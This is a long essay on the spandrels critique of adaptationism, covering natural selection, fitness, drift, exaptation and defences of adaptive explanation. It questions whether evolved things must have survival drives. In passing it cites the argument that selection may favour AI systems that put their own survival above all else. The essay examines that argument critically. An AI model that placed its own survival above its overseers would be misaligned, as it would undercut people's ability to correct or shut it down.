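# The spandrels critique of adaptationism and what it implies for predicting evolved drives

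## Natural selection, adaptation and the inference from evolution to survival drives

The spandrels critique is an argument in evolutionary biology against the habit of explaining every trait of a living thing as something that natural selection built for a purpose. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin published it in 1979, in a paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an important episode in a much older dispute. They were criticising adaptationism, which is the view that selection explains most traits of interest or, in a milder form, the rule that researchers should look for such an explanation first.

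The dispute matters outside biology because it bears on a common argument. According to this argument, natural selection shaped animals, and animals flee from predators, fight over food and defend territory, so anything that selection shapes will try to stay alive and gather resources. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what selection is and on what else shapes living things.

### What natural selection requires

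Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when three conditions hold. The usual source for these conditions is *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), a review written nine years before the critique, which reduced Darwin's theory to them. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness). The contribution that parents make to later generations correlates with the contribution their offspring make (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will evolve. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, by the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, but goes on to offer replacements for it.

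*Adaptation*, by the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, uses the peppered moths of industrial England as its simple case, and they meet all three conditions. Some moths were white and some were black. Factory soot had blackened the tree trunks where the moths rested, so birds found and ate the white ones more easily. Moths passed their colour on to their offspring, and the population changed from mostly white to mostly black.

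Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not include scarcity, although Darwin came to his idea through Malthus's essay on overpopulation. If two strains of bacteria divide at different speeds in more broth than they can use, they are already under selection in Lewontin's sense, because the faster strain makes up a growing share of the population while taking nothing from the slower one. Darwin himself wrote of a plant at the edge of a desert struggling against the drought rather than against a rival. Competition over resources is very common under selection but is not part of its definition, which counts against the view that selection as such produces a drive to acquire resources.

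The list does not include minds either. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, some of which copied faster than the original. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant variant took 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. Selection was strong and quick, even though the molecules had no drives. When biologists write that selection "favours" a trait, they mean only that its bearers tend to leave more descendants.

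### Fitness and chance

Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of descendants to later generations. The word "expected" is meant to meet an old objection. If the fittest organisms are by definition those that leave the most offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true whatever happens and explains nothing. Most philosophers of biology respond by treating fitness as a disposition, like fragility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. Just as a fragile glass may never break, a black moth on a sooty trunk can be fitter than its white neighbour and still die without offspring.

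Quantifying the disposition is harder. A first attempt counts one organism as fitter than another if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. But a bird that hatches too many chicks may have so little food for each that they all starve, in which case hatching fewer would have been fitter. Steady reproduction also matters. Suppose one type of organism has two offspring every year, and another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but after ten years the first type has multiplied by 1,024 and the second by 243 (the encyclopedia gives 512 for the first, which is one doubling short).

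Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a measure in 2013 that copes with such cases. They take every line of descent an individual might have, average the logarithms of the lines' sizes, weighted by probability, and calculate the growth per generation as the number of generations increases without limit. The steady type then scores 2 and the fluctuating type about 1.73, the square root of three. Philosophers still dispute whether any single formula covers every case. Length of life does not appear in this one, and staying alive raises fitness only so far as it leads to descendants. As a case where survival and reproduction conflict, Lewontin cites the American evolutionary biologist George Williams, who explained the decline and death of ageing animals as a consequence of selection for faster reproduction earlier in life.

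Gene frequencies in a finite population can also change by chance, a process called genetic drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large handful will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small one may not, and over many rounds of drawing the proportions change at random. Similarly, if birds hunting moths could not tell black ones from white, some moths would die and others breed, but colour would not affect which. The philosopher of biology Roberta Millstein has argued that this causal irrelevance distinguishes drift from selection, even when their outcomes look alike.

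Drift is stronger in small populations, where variants disappear faster and a single variant takes over sooner. It can make a trait universal even if the trait never helped its bearers. Biologists have argued since the 1950s over the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*, whose shells are pink, brown or yellow with zero to five bands, in proportions that differ between populations. Each local mixture may suit its surroundings, or some may be accidents of drift, and the proportions alone do not show which.

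### Adaptation

An adaptation is a trait that spread because of an effect that raised its bearers' fitness. Blackness in the moths qualifies. Lloyd points out that biologists also use the word in a stricter sense, which she adopts, for a mechanism that selection has built up by accumulating small changes. The moths don't fit this sense, because selection only made an existing type common. The woodpecker is a better example. It has a beak with a chisel tip, a skull with a spongy lining that absorbs the shock of drilling, membranes that protect the eyes, and a barbed, sticky tongue whose supporting bones wrap around the skull. In the red-bellied woodpecker, the tongue extends to three times the length of the bill.

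A disposition to protect oneself against all sorts of dangers would presumably have to be an adaptation like the woodpecker's, since it needs ways to recognise dangers and act on them. Showing that such a disposition would be useful is not enough to show that selection produced it. According to Lloyd, a biologist also has to identify the population, the variation in the trait, its genetic basis, the link between the trait and fitness, and the feature of the environment that exerts the selection pressure. Williams called adaptation an "onerous" concept, meaning that whoever claims an adaptation bears the burden of proof.

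### The gene's-eye view

Williams also made the best-known argument about what selection preserves, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), using Socrates as his example. In the passage reproduced in *GC Williams and Socrates* (2013), he describes Socrates as a product of the genes his parents gave him, his experiences, and growth that depended on many meals. Socrates may have left plenty of children, but the hemlock destroyed his body, and nothing has duplicated it since.

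Socrates' genotype, the particular combination of genes he carried, did not outlast him. A body shuffles its genes when it makes sperm and eggs, and each sperm or egg carries only half of them, so the combination breaks up in every generation. In *Foxes in the Show*, Dawkins quotes Williams: "Socrates' genes may be with us yet, but not his genotype." Cumulative change needs something that lasts long enough for changes to build up, and only genes, or short stretches of genetic material, last that long, in the form of copies. Williams made this argument for decades. In *A Package of Information* he described long-term evolution in sexually reproducing populations as depending on how well competing genes survive relative to one another.

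Richard Dawkins, a British zoologist, made this gene's-eye view famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Critics have objected that selection never acts on a gene in isolation, since the bird eats the whole moth. They add that the same gene can help in one body and harm in another. For example, one copy of the human sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Defenders of the gene's-eye view can accept both points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes their distinction between replicators, which make copies of themselves, and vehicles or interactors, the bodies that interact with the environment as wholes and on which selection acts directly. Moths are vehicles in this sense, and their genes are replicators that become more or less common as birds eat the moths.

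"Selfish" is a technical metaphor here, and it describes effects. Dawkins, replying to his critics, gives the example of an oak tree, which has no emotions and cannot calculate. He would call the oak altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than suited it best and so spared neighbouring saplings its shade. A gene is selfish in the sense that its effects tend to multiply its own copies, and one way to multiply them is to sacrifice the body that carries it. Close relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene, so a gene that leads an animal to risk its life for them can spread. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, mention social insects that die defending the hive and parents that risk their lives for their young. Lewontin cites maternal care in general, since a mother who shares her food lowers her own chance of survival, but without the sharing there would be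 no offspring.

A gene can also spread through a population while harming some of the bodies that carry it. Some house mice have a gene called *t*. In males with one copy, about 85 per cent of the effective sperm carry *t*, instead of the expected half. This bias can spread the gene even though males with two copies are completely sterile. The spread of *t* therefore does not show that these mice evolved to look after themselves in this respect.

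In the first chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins wrote that gene selfishness "will usually give rise to selfishness in individual behaviour", though he added that in special circumstances a gene does best through a limited form of altruism. The word "usually" makes this a claim about how often the same behaviour benefits both genes and the bodies that carry them. That claim needs separate evidence, because the persistence of genes does not establish it.

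### The survival presumption

A survival drive is a general disposition to preserve oneself across many situations, not a narrow response to one threat. The survival presumption is the assumption that anything shaped by selection will have such drives. Some writers on artificial intelligence rely on it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a film *The Guardian* released in 2023 that if advanced AI systems are not programmed correctly, natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". Boudry and Friederich quote this remark at the head of their paper. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has developed a similar argument in full.

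There are good reasons for the presumption. A dead animal leaves no more offspring, and a starving one leaves few. Boudry and Friederich doubt that the conclusion carries over to AI, but they accept that in the living world an instinct for self-preservation and for obtaining resources raises fitness in virtually all circumstances, with exceptions such as bees that defend their hive. Still, inferring that something has a survival drive because selection shaped it requires four separate claims.

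1. Selection is acting. The population must contain heritable variation, and the variation must make a difference to how many descendants its bearers leave. Competition and copying are not enough. Most computer viruses, as Boudry and Friederich observe, spread at different rates but do not mutate, so there is little for selection to build on.

2. Selection explains the trait. Even in a population under selection, a given trait may have become common by drift, or may be a side effect of some other trait, which is what Gould and Lewontin meant by a spandrel. Or growth and development may produce few alternatives for selection to choose among.

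3. What selection favours is the survival of the individual carrying the trait. Fitness counts descendants. Where an early burst of reproduction, or the rescue of kin, yields more descendants than a long life does, selection will favour the shorter life.

4. The result is a general drive. The moths were under about as direct a threat to life as an animal can be, and what changed was the colour of their wings. Selection against a particular danger may produce camouflage, or a reflex that one smell or one shape sets off, and an animal with many such reflexes can look from outside as though it had a single purpose. The way to tell the difference is to confront it with a danger its ancestors never met.

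Each of the four claims can fail even if the earlier ones hold, so moderate doubts add up. For example, if each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about a 41 per cent chance. These numbers are only illustrative, and a survival drive could be more likely than the chain, because it might also arise by some other route, in an animal or in anything else.

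## Gould and Lewontin's 1979 critique of adaptive explanations

In 1978 the Royal Society of London held a symposium on adaptation and asked Lewontin to present the opposing view. Lewontin disliked flying and Gould wanted to go to England, so they agreed on a joint paper. By Gould's account in *The Pattern of Life's History*, he wrote nearly all of it. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) complained that biologists assume selection explains whatever trait they are studying. Inferring survival drives from selection relies on the same assumption.

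### The dome and Dr Pangloss

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on round arches that meet at right angles. Each pair of neighbouring arches leaves a tapering, roughly triangular space below the dome. Gould and Lewontin called these four spaces spandrels. Each holds a mosaic of an evangelist seated above a man who represents a biblical river and pours water from a pitcher into the narrowing corner. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces to hold them. Even the design of the dome seems to follow from the spandrels, since its circles of angels, disciples and virtues are divided into quarters, one above each spandrel, although a round dome doesn't require four divisions.

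Setting a round dome on four arches produces four tapering triangles, with or without mosaics. The triangles came first, and the artists made good use of them. A biological spandrel is likewise a side effect, whether or not it later proved useful.

Gould and Lewontin's second architectural example was King's College Chapel in Cambridge. Open spaces run along the middle of its vaulted ceiling where the stone fans meet, and the builders decorated them with Tudor roses and portcullises. Someone who thought the vault was there for the sake of the roses would be reasoning like Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything exists for the best purpose. Pangloss says that "legs were clearly intended for breeches, and we wear them."

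Their third example was closer to biology. The anthropologist Michael Harner had proposed in 1977 that the Aztecs practised human sacrifice because they were short of meat, and the biologist E. O. Wilson had used the idea to illustrate an inherited human taste for meat. Gould and Lewontin preferred the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's view that the sacrifices were part of a whole culture, expressing its cosmology and upholding social ranks and tribute between cities. Some people ate parts of the bodies this system produced, but it was a poor way to supply protein, since only people of high status ate the meat and they ate only the limbs.

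### The adaptationist programme

Gould and Lewontin described the standard procedure as having two steps. A biologist first divides the organism into traits and explains each as the best possible design for some function. When a trait turns out to be less than ideal, the biologist brings in trade-offs, arguing that no part can be perfect without making others worse, so the flaw must contribute to the best design of the whole. Pangloss reasons the same way when he justifies his syphilis by saying that Columbus brought it back from the West Indies, and that without that voyage Europe would have no chocolate.

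Gould and Lewontin object to the first step because organisms do not come already divided into traits. The human chin, for example, forms where two regions of growth in the jaw interact, though it looks like a part with its own purpose. A biologist who treats it as a separate trait will look for the reason selection added it, although selection may not have added it separately. The same question arises for a "survival drive", because anyone who explains how selection built one is assuming that an animal's responses to danger form one system.

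Under this procedure, the second step means that traits that work well and traits that work poorly both count as products of selection, so no observation about how well a trait works could point to another cause.

Gould and Lewontin expected biologists to protest that they accepted causes of evolution other than natural selection. They replied that people often defend a favoured explanation by admitting its rivals in principle but allowing them too little scope to matter. Their example was genetic drift, which biologists commonly dismissed as important only in populations so small that they would soon die out.

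They went on to describe four habits of argument that keep an adaptive explanation alive after the evidence has gone against it.

1. *Replace the failed story with another of the same kind.* Some clams and related shellfish have a zigzag line where the two halves of the shell meet. Biologists once thought it strengthened the shell and later thought it acted as a sieve against large particles. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the newer story might be right. They asked why the failure of one purpose should always start a search for another.

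2. *Assume that some adaptive story must be true, even if nobody can say which.* Two researchers, Costa and Bisol, looked in the deep sea for a link between genetic variety and the stability of the environment and found none. They concluded that the different animal groups must have different adaptive strategies.

3. *Blame ignorance of how the organism lives.* Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, held that every detail of colour and form in land snails was adaptive, even where different snails seemed to share one environment. Differences in sunshine, wind or insects too slight for people to notice might matter greatly to a snail.

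4. *Attend only to present use.* A label at Boston's Museum of Science called the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* a puzzle and suggested that they may have helped the animal to get up from lying down. Perhaps they did, but a use for small legs is no explanation of why they became small.

Each of these moves is sometimes reasonable. Wallace may have been right about some snails, and a researcher whose first idea fails ought to try a second. But if a researcher allows all four moves at once, no result counts against the general belief that the trait is an adaptation.

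### The bluebird experiments

The paper's most detailed case is a dispute about mountain bluebirds. In 1976 David Barash published a test of whether the males guard against being cuckolded. While the male was away looking for food, Barash placed a stuffed male near the nest, then counted the returning male's aggressive approaches to the model and to his own mate. He did this three times at each of two nests, at ten-day intervals, once before the female laid and twice afterwards.

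In the first trial the males were very aggressive towards the model and less so, though still substantially, towards their mates. Over the next two trials, aggression towards the model fell steadily and aggression towards the mates dropped almost to zero. Barash thought this made evolutionary sense because a rival can father the chicks only before the eggs are laid. Until then, a male benefits from attacking an intruder and perhaps from driving off an unfaithful mate, provided he can find another.

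Gould and Lewontin pointed out that a simpler explanation predicts the same results. By the second trial, the male may have recognised the model as the fake he had seen ten days before. Barash showed the model to the same birds in the same order, so the number of previous encounters rose as nesting progressed, and his data cannot show which of the two changed the males' behaviour. Two nests was also a small sample. He could easily have separated the two explanations by showing the model to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. An attack by those males would count against Barash's explanation, while ignoring the model would count against the explanation that males had learned to recognise a fake.

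In 1978 Morton and colleagues repeated Barash's experiment with a close relative, the eastern bluebird, and added a stuffed female. They had hoped to confirm his result but found no sign that males guarded against cuckoldry. Males did not attack their mates after inspecting the model at any stage of nesting. Females attacked the stuffed female more than males attacked the stuffed male.

Morton and colleagues explained their result without concluding that Barash's story was doubtful. They suggested that spare females might be scarce among eastern bluebirds and plentiful among mountain bluebirds, so that only a mountain bluebird male could risk being aggressive towards his mate. Both results would then agree with evolutionary theory, they wrote, "as we presume any careful study would". Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if it cannot fail in careful study.

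The charge is fair within limits, but the failed repetition weakens Barash's claim less than it seems to. It used another species, and Morton's conjecture about scarce females might be true. Someone could test it by counting unpaired females in both species. The repetition also didn't settle whether Barash's males had learned to recognise the model, because the eastern males never attacked their mates, so there was no decline to explain.

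An adaptive story can be proved wrong if it includes a detail that can be checked. Gould and Lewontin give an example from the memoirs of Francis Galton, a pioneer of the study of fingerprints. The philosopher Herbert Spencer told Galton that the ridges on the fingertips obviously protected the delicate openings of the sweat glands, which must therefore lie in the valleys between them. Galton replied that the argument was beautiful and deserved to be true, but that the openings run along the crests. Adaptive stories become unfalsifiable when people accept them before checking such details and replace them without penalty when they fail.

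Explanations based on survival drives can have the same fault. If an animal flees, an observer can say that it wants to live. If it stands and fights over food, the observer can say that it is securing what it needs to live. If it dies defending its young, the observer can appeal instead to the survival of its genes. An account that fits all three behaviors doesn't predict any of them. To be testable, it would have to specify in advance which one to expect and when.

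### Five alternatives to immediate adaptation

Gould and Lewontin then listed five other ways in which a trait could come to be as it is.

Chance can produce a trait without selection or adaptation, as when a few immigrants start an isolated population with only a sample of the parent population's genes. Drift can even make a harmful version of a gene universal or eliminate a useful one. How often this happens depends on population size and the strength of selection.

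Selection may also act on one part of the body and change another. Gould and Lewontin used this idea to explain the small front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*, whose relatives, such as the allosaurs, had longer and more conventionally useful front limbs. They thought the front legs probably shrank as the head and hind legs evolved to be larger, because the sizes of different body parts are often linked during growth. They said that biologists could test this by measuring how body parts scale, but they did not report having done so.

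Gould and Lewontin had better evidence about brains. Among adults of a single warm-blooded species, brain size rises with body size raised to a power of between 0.2 and 0.4, so a body twice as heavy has a brain about 15 to 32 per cent heavier. Biologists, including Gould by his own admission, had looked for the advantage of this relationship. But when the geneticist Russell Lande examined breeding experiments on mice, he found that selection for body size alone gave a power of 0.35, which is within the usual range.

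Gould and Lewontin gave another example of a by-product that bears directly on self-preservation. Certain mites, flies and beetles feed on fungi that are abundant but short-lived, and females in all three groups independently evolved to reproduce while still larvae. The young grow inside their mother, eat her from within and emerge from the empty shell, and a few days later their own young do the same to them. Gould and Lewontin argued that the mothers' larval form needs no explanation of its own, since it is a by-product of selection for a fast turnover of generations. The case also shows selection favouring a life that ends within days, with no sign that the mother's survival past that point mattered.

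Selection does not always improve an organism's fit to its environment, and a good fit can arise without selection. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs can spread without making its carriers better suited to their surroundings. Sponges and corals often have shapes well suited to the local currents, but the current itself may mould the shape as the colony grows. Gould and Lewontin could be sure of this in numerous cases, because genetically identical members of one colony take different shapes in different spots. People who move to high altitude adjust in a similar way, and their children do not inherit the adjustment. As Gould and Lewontin acknowledged, the capacity to adjust is presumably inherited, and selection may well have shaped it. So the sponge and coral example rules out selection for the particular shape, but not selection for a body able to take many shapes.

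In other cases selection did produce the adaptation, but it does not explain why populations have different versions of it. The land snail *Cerion* lives in the West Indies, and on rocky, windy coasts its shells are almost always white, thick and squat, for ordinary adaptive reasons. The snails can grow white shells in two ways, thick shells in two ways and squat shells in three, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Which route a population took depends on which changes happened to come first, so a forecaster who knew only the environment could predict that a coastal shell would be white but not how it became white.

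Last, an organism may find a use for something that was already there, as the mosaicists did. The German palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher studied a chevron pattern that recurs across the molluscs as ridges, grooves, colours and internal structures. It probably arises from the way the shell-producing tissue grows, and simple computer simulations can generate it. In most cases it seems to do nothing. Some clams have coloured chevrons but live buried in sediment, or have an outer layer too thick for the colours to be seen. In a few species the chevrons are useful. One flattened clam, *Corculum cardissa*, lies with its rear end upward, and translucent triangles there let light through an otherwise opaque shell to the algae living inside. The algae don't explain why the chevron pattern exists, just as the mosaics of the evangelists don't explain why St Mark's has triangular spaces.

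Seilacher's work is the strongest evidence in the paper because he looked for signs that would distinguish the two explanations, rather than only offering a rival one. A pattern that is invisible in life, or that occurs in only a few individuals, is unlikely to be an adaptation. Low variability can be a sign of adaptation. In one species, the chevrons camouflage the animal among the branching colonies on which it lives, and the pattern varies much less between individuals than it does in other species, as expected if selection had removed poor matches.

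### What the critique leaves in place

Gould and Lewontin wrote that Darwin regarded natural selection as the most important mechanism of evolution, and added "as do we". They also shared his annoyance at readers who claimed he thought it was the only one. In the last edition of the *Origin of Species*, Darwin complained that he had said from the start that selection was "the main, but not the exclusive means of modification". Gould and Lewontin also rejected the view of some continental biologists that an unknown internal force must have built the basic plans of animal bodies, calling it close to mysticism.

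Gould and Lewontin's positive claim is that selection pushes a population to change, but the organism's history and growth limit where it can go. Gould illustrated this with a comparison from Galton. If variation were equally available in every direction, a population would be like a billiard ball, going wherever selection pushed it. He thought it was more like a solid with many flat faces, which still needs a push but can only come to rest on one of its faces. Gould and Lewontin argued that such limits are often more interesting and more important than selection in determining which paths evolution takes. They gave few measurements to support the comparison, and the later evidence on how development limits variation matters more than their assertion.

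In his later account, Gould also conceded that he knew of no way to build well-adapted structures except by natural selection. A general survival drive would be such a structure, so the critique gives little reason to think that an animal with one would have got it by accident. The critique applies to an earlier step, inferring from one or more useful responses that selection built a general drive.

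### Exaptation

After the critique, biologists still had no word for useful traits that selection had not built for their present use. In 1982 Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba proposed calling them *exaptations*, and suggested keeping *adaptation* for features that selection built for their current role.

Gould often used birds' wings as an example. Five per cent of a wing is not enough for flight, so the earliest stages must have served some other purpose, and watching a bird fly will not reveal what it was. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, gives the simpler example of snails, whose coiled shells can leave a hollow along the axis that some snails use as a brood chamber. He also counted as spandrels the masculinised genitals of female hyenas, the shoulder hump of the giant Irish deer and several important features of the human mind.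 Reading and writing, for example, are far too recent for selection to have built the brain for them.

A spandrel is a trait that arose as a by-product, and an exaptation is a trait with a present use that does not explain its origin. The snail's hollow is both. The chevrons on a buried clam are a spandrel but not an exaptation, because they have no use. A wing that first spread because it did some other job was an adaptation for that job and became an exaptation for flight. Most traits that seem purpose-built probably have some ancestor that did something else, so the term "exaptation" is useful only with a claim about which use came first. Selection can also refine a part that has taken on a new use, as it seems to have done with the camouflaged clam, so a trait that began as a by-product may have details that are adaptations.

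Pievani and Sanguettoli, in *The Evolution of Exaptation, and How Exaptation Survived Dennett's Criticism*, recall that Gould borrowed a phrase of Thomas Huxley's in his last major book to say that he was prepared to go to the stake for the word. The idea has since become ordinary, and *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* counts exaptation, constraint and spandrel among the concepts of normal textbook biology.

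Exaptation bears on the survival presumption in two ways. It is a reason not to infer an animal's evolutionary past from its present behaviour. It also means that a disposition which selection favoured for one purpose may later serve self-preservation, so a survival drive could exist even without past selection for one.

### The dispute over the architecture

Gould began with a building because he thought a biological example would alarm the strict Darwinians in the audience. He expected no one to object to the building, but critics debated it for years.

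Some of the criticism was about the word "spandrel". Philip Steadman's *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)* explains that, strictly, a spandrel is the flat triangle left on either side of an arch in a rectangular frame. The curved triangles under a dome are pendentives, and in 1997 the biologist Alasdair Houston suggested that this was the better term. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a more serious objection in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that the builders could have supported the dome on brackets, or on squinches, which are small arches built across the corners of the square. They chose pendentives largely for their looks, so the triangles were designed and, in biological terms, would be adaptations.

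Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering, challenged both sides in 1996. Pendentives carry the weight of the dome down to the columns, and heavy masonry behind each one stops the dome from pushing the columns outward, so they do more than fill space. Dennett's alternatives would have worked only for much smaller domes, so the builders had less choice than he supposed.

Gould replied in 1997 that he and Lewontin had been talking about two properties of the pendentives, their number (four) and their roughly triangular shape. Both follow from putting a dome on four arches, regardless of how much load they carry. He also proposed using "spandrel" for any space left over in a design, which would include the pendentives.

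The answer works, but if the number and outline of the pendentives are by-products while their thickness and masonry serve a function, then whether "the pendentive" is a spandrel depends on which property one asks about. Gould and Lewontin's own point about the chin thus applies to their favourite example. Dennett's objection also holds in part, because calling a feature unavoidable requires knowing what else could have been built. An engineer can work that out for a cathedral, but for an animal it takes evidence about which variants its development can produce.

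The biological argument does not depend on the architecture of San Marco, and Steadman calls the engineering dispute tangential to it. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) uses "spandrel" for a by-product that may well have a function, and notes that the spandrels of San Marco help to hold up the cathedral. It describes a mathematical model in which the human brain expanded as a by-product of selection for a larger number of mature egg follicles in the ovaries. In the model, larger brains raise fitness early in human evolution and slightly lower it later on. The model shows that the brain could have expanded this way, but not that it did. Unlike most of Gould and Lewontin's by-product claims, though, this one comes with quantities that someone can check.

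### How far chosen examples can go

According to *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, the merits of Gould and Lewontin's paper are still disputed, whereas both supporters and opponents of group selection accept the force of Williams's demand that biologists use the concept of adaptation sparingly. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* (2016) describes Gould and Lewontin's argument as purely qualitative and centred on a metaphor.

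Gould and Lewontin's cases, among them a shellfish, a museum label and two bluebird nests, show that trained people do accept adaptive stories without testing the alternatives. They can't show how often this happens, because Gould and Lewontin picked them. A well-read critic could find half a dozen weak explanations in the literature whether one in a hundred was weak or one in two. To estimate the rate, someone would have to list published explanations without knowing which were good, retest them and count the failures. Gould and Lewontin did not do this, although their phrase "a common procedure among evolutionists" is a claim about frequency.

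Some of Gould and Lewontin's own alternatives have the same weakness. Their account of the tyrannosaur's front legs as a by-product is plausible, but they criticized others for treating plausibility as sufficient. They "strongly suspect" that Aztec cannibalism was secondary. The explanations of the chevrons and the mouse brains are better supported, because in each case someone had evidence that could have contradicted the explanation.

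If selection can leave behind traits it never favoured, then nobody can infer a survival drive merely from the fact that something evolved, and the survival presumption is false as a claim about everything shaped by selection, because a single counterexample refutes a universal claim. These examples don't refute the weaker claim that evolved things will usually have such drives, since it allows for exceptions and can only be tested by counting the cases on both sides.

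## Defences of adaptationism as a research rule and as a claim about nature

Some biologists and philosophers defended adaptationism as a research habit of first asking what a trait is for. Others defended it as a claim about nature, that selection has shaped most of what biologists find there. The survival presumption needs the claim about nature, because researchers can usefully follow the habit without knowing in advance what they will find.

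### What an optimality model tests

The biologist John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in 1978, a year before the critique appeared. These models calculate the form or behaviour that would give an organism the highest fitness, so that researchers can compare the answer with real animals. They require assumptions about the animal's options, what selection maximises (food gathered per minute often stands in for fitness) and heredity. Maynard Smith argued that the comparison tests these assumptions rather than whether nature is optimal, which the modeller takes for granted.

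Suppose a starling carries insects to its nest, and the round-trip flight takes 60 seconds. The first insect takes 5 seconds to catch, the second 10, the third 15 and so on, because a full beak makes catching harder. The bird delivers food fastest by bringing home five insects per trip, or about 2.2 a minute. If real starlings bring home three, a researcher following Maynard Smith would suspect that the model lacks something, such as the need to look up for hawks, rather than conclude that starlings are badly designed. If looking up lengthens the catches to 12, 24, 36 seconds and so on, the best load falls to three. She can test this by timing the catches, and may find that she was wrong.

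Without that last step the revision is worthless, because the 12 seconds came from working backwards from three insects, and a modeller with enough freedom could do the same for almost any load. Pierce and Ollason (1987) found flaws in the logic, theory and evidence of research on optimal foraging, which assumes that strategies that maximise fitness will exist in nature. They did not question the theory of evolution, but they thought their arguments also counted against adaptationist explanations of animal form and behaviour more widely.

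Maynard Smith admitted that optimisation methods could not be useful if organisms were not well adapted to survive and reproduce. His method therefore depends on selection having produced good, though not necessarily perfect, adaptations in the kinds of trait he studied.

### Asking what a trait is for

In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr agreed with much of Gould and Lewontin's critique, including its objections to unsupported stories and to explaining an organism piece by piece. But he thought these were faults in how some people carried out the programme, and that the programme itself was sound.

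Mayr's main argument was that the question "what is this for?" has been enormously productive. Asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood. Mayr thought that without such questions biologists would probably still not know what the thymus, the spleen or the pituitary gland does. He also described the large albatrosses, which raise a single chick every second year and do not start breeding until they are six to eight years old. Only the most experienced birds breed successfully in the stormy southern seas where they live, so Mayr concluded that selection favours the delay despite the low fertility.

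Mayr's second argument was that biologists should try selective explanations first, and call a trait a product of chance, tentatively, only after all of those have failed. Almost any evolutionary change might have happened by chance, he wrote, and probably no one can ever prove that a particular one did. But a biologist can make selection probable by showing that it would favour the trait.

Gould and Lewontin ridiculed researchers who replace one failed adaptive story with another. Mayr answered that all sciences work this way, and gave the example of bird navigation, where researchers tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers already knew that birds find their way home. Some mechanism had to exist, so ruling out one candidate made the others more likely. With a given trait, researchers don't know beforehand that there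 is a function to find.

The argument about chance has a similar gap, because showing that selection would favour a trait does not show that selection produced it. Traits can also arise as side effects, and there can be positive evidence that they did, as with the chevrons on buried clams. Many molecular biologists now reverse Mayr's order. They start from the genetic pattern that chance alone would produce and bring in selection when the data depart from it.

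Mayr also argued that Gould and Lewontin's alternatives all rest ultimately on natural selection and are therefore legitimate parts of the adaptationist programme. The human chin, for instance, may be a compromise between two growth fields, each under selection. Including these alternatives makes the programme more reasonable but less informative. If it allows for by-products, relics of ancestral development and accidents of the route a lineage took, a biologist can accept it in full and still not know what trait to expect in a new case.

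The philosopher Daniel Dennett came to the dispute from the study of animal minds. In *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology* (1983) he recommended treating an animal as if it had beliefs and desires, predicting its behaviour on that basis, and checking the prediction. For example, vervet monkeys give an alarm call when they see a leopard. The caller may want the others to climb to safety, or the sight of a leopard may simply trigger the call. If the call is a simple reflex, a monkey should give it even when no others can hear. Dennett reported a fieldworker's observation that males travelling alone between groups climb a tree in silence, which counts against the simple reflex.

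Dennett thought adaptationists reason in the same way, by assuming good design, deriving a prediction and testing it. He compared Gould and Lewontin's arguments to those of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who opposed explaining behaviour by mental states. Dennett concluded that Gould and Lewontin had pointed out pitfalls for careless users of the method but had raised no fundamental objection to it.

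In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett described adaptationism as reverse engineering. Engineers who take apart a rival firm's device assume that each part is there for a reason, and they learn how the device works by looking for those reasons. He also claimed that adaptationist thinking "is not optional". Godfrey-Smith (2001) replies in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* that people who call a scientific approach inevitable have a terrible record. Kant wrote in 1790 that it was absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain a blade of grass by natural laws without design, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* less than seventy years later.

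Reverse engineering does describe how biologists found out what many organs do. But an engineer knows that somebody designed the device, whereas a biologist has to establish that selection built the trait. Both start with something they can already examine.

### Special design

Reverse-engineering an animal requires a way to recognise parts that have no purpose. Williams supplied one in 1966 with the test of special design, which is whether a trait fits its supposed function too well for the fit to be an accident. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998) applied the test to psychology in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, listing the signs of special design as complexity, economy, efficiency, reliability, precision and functionality. On their account, calling a trait an adaptation is a probability judgement that such a combination is very unlikely to have arisen by chance or as a side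 effect. Each further feature that serves the same function makes those alternatives less likely.

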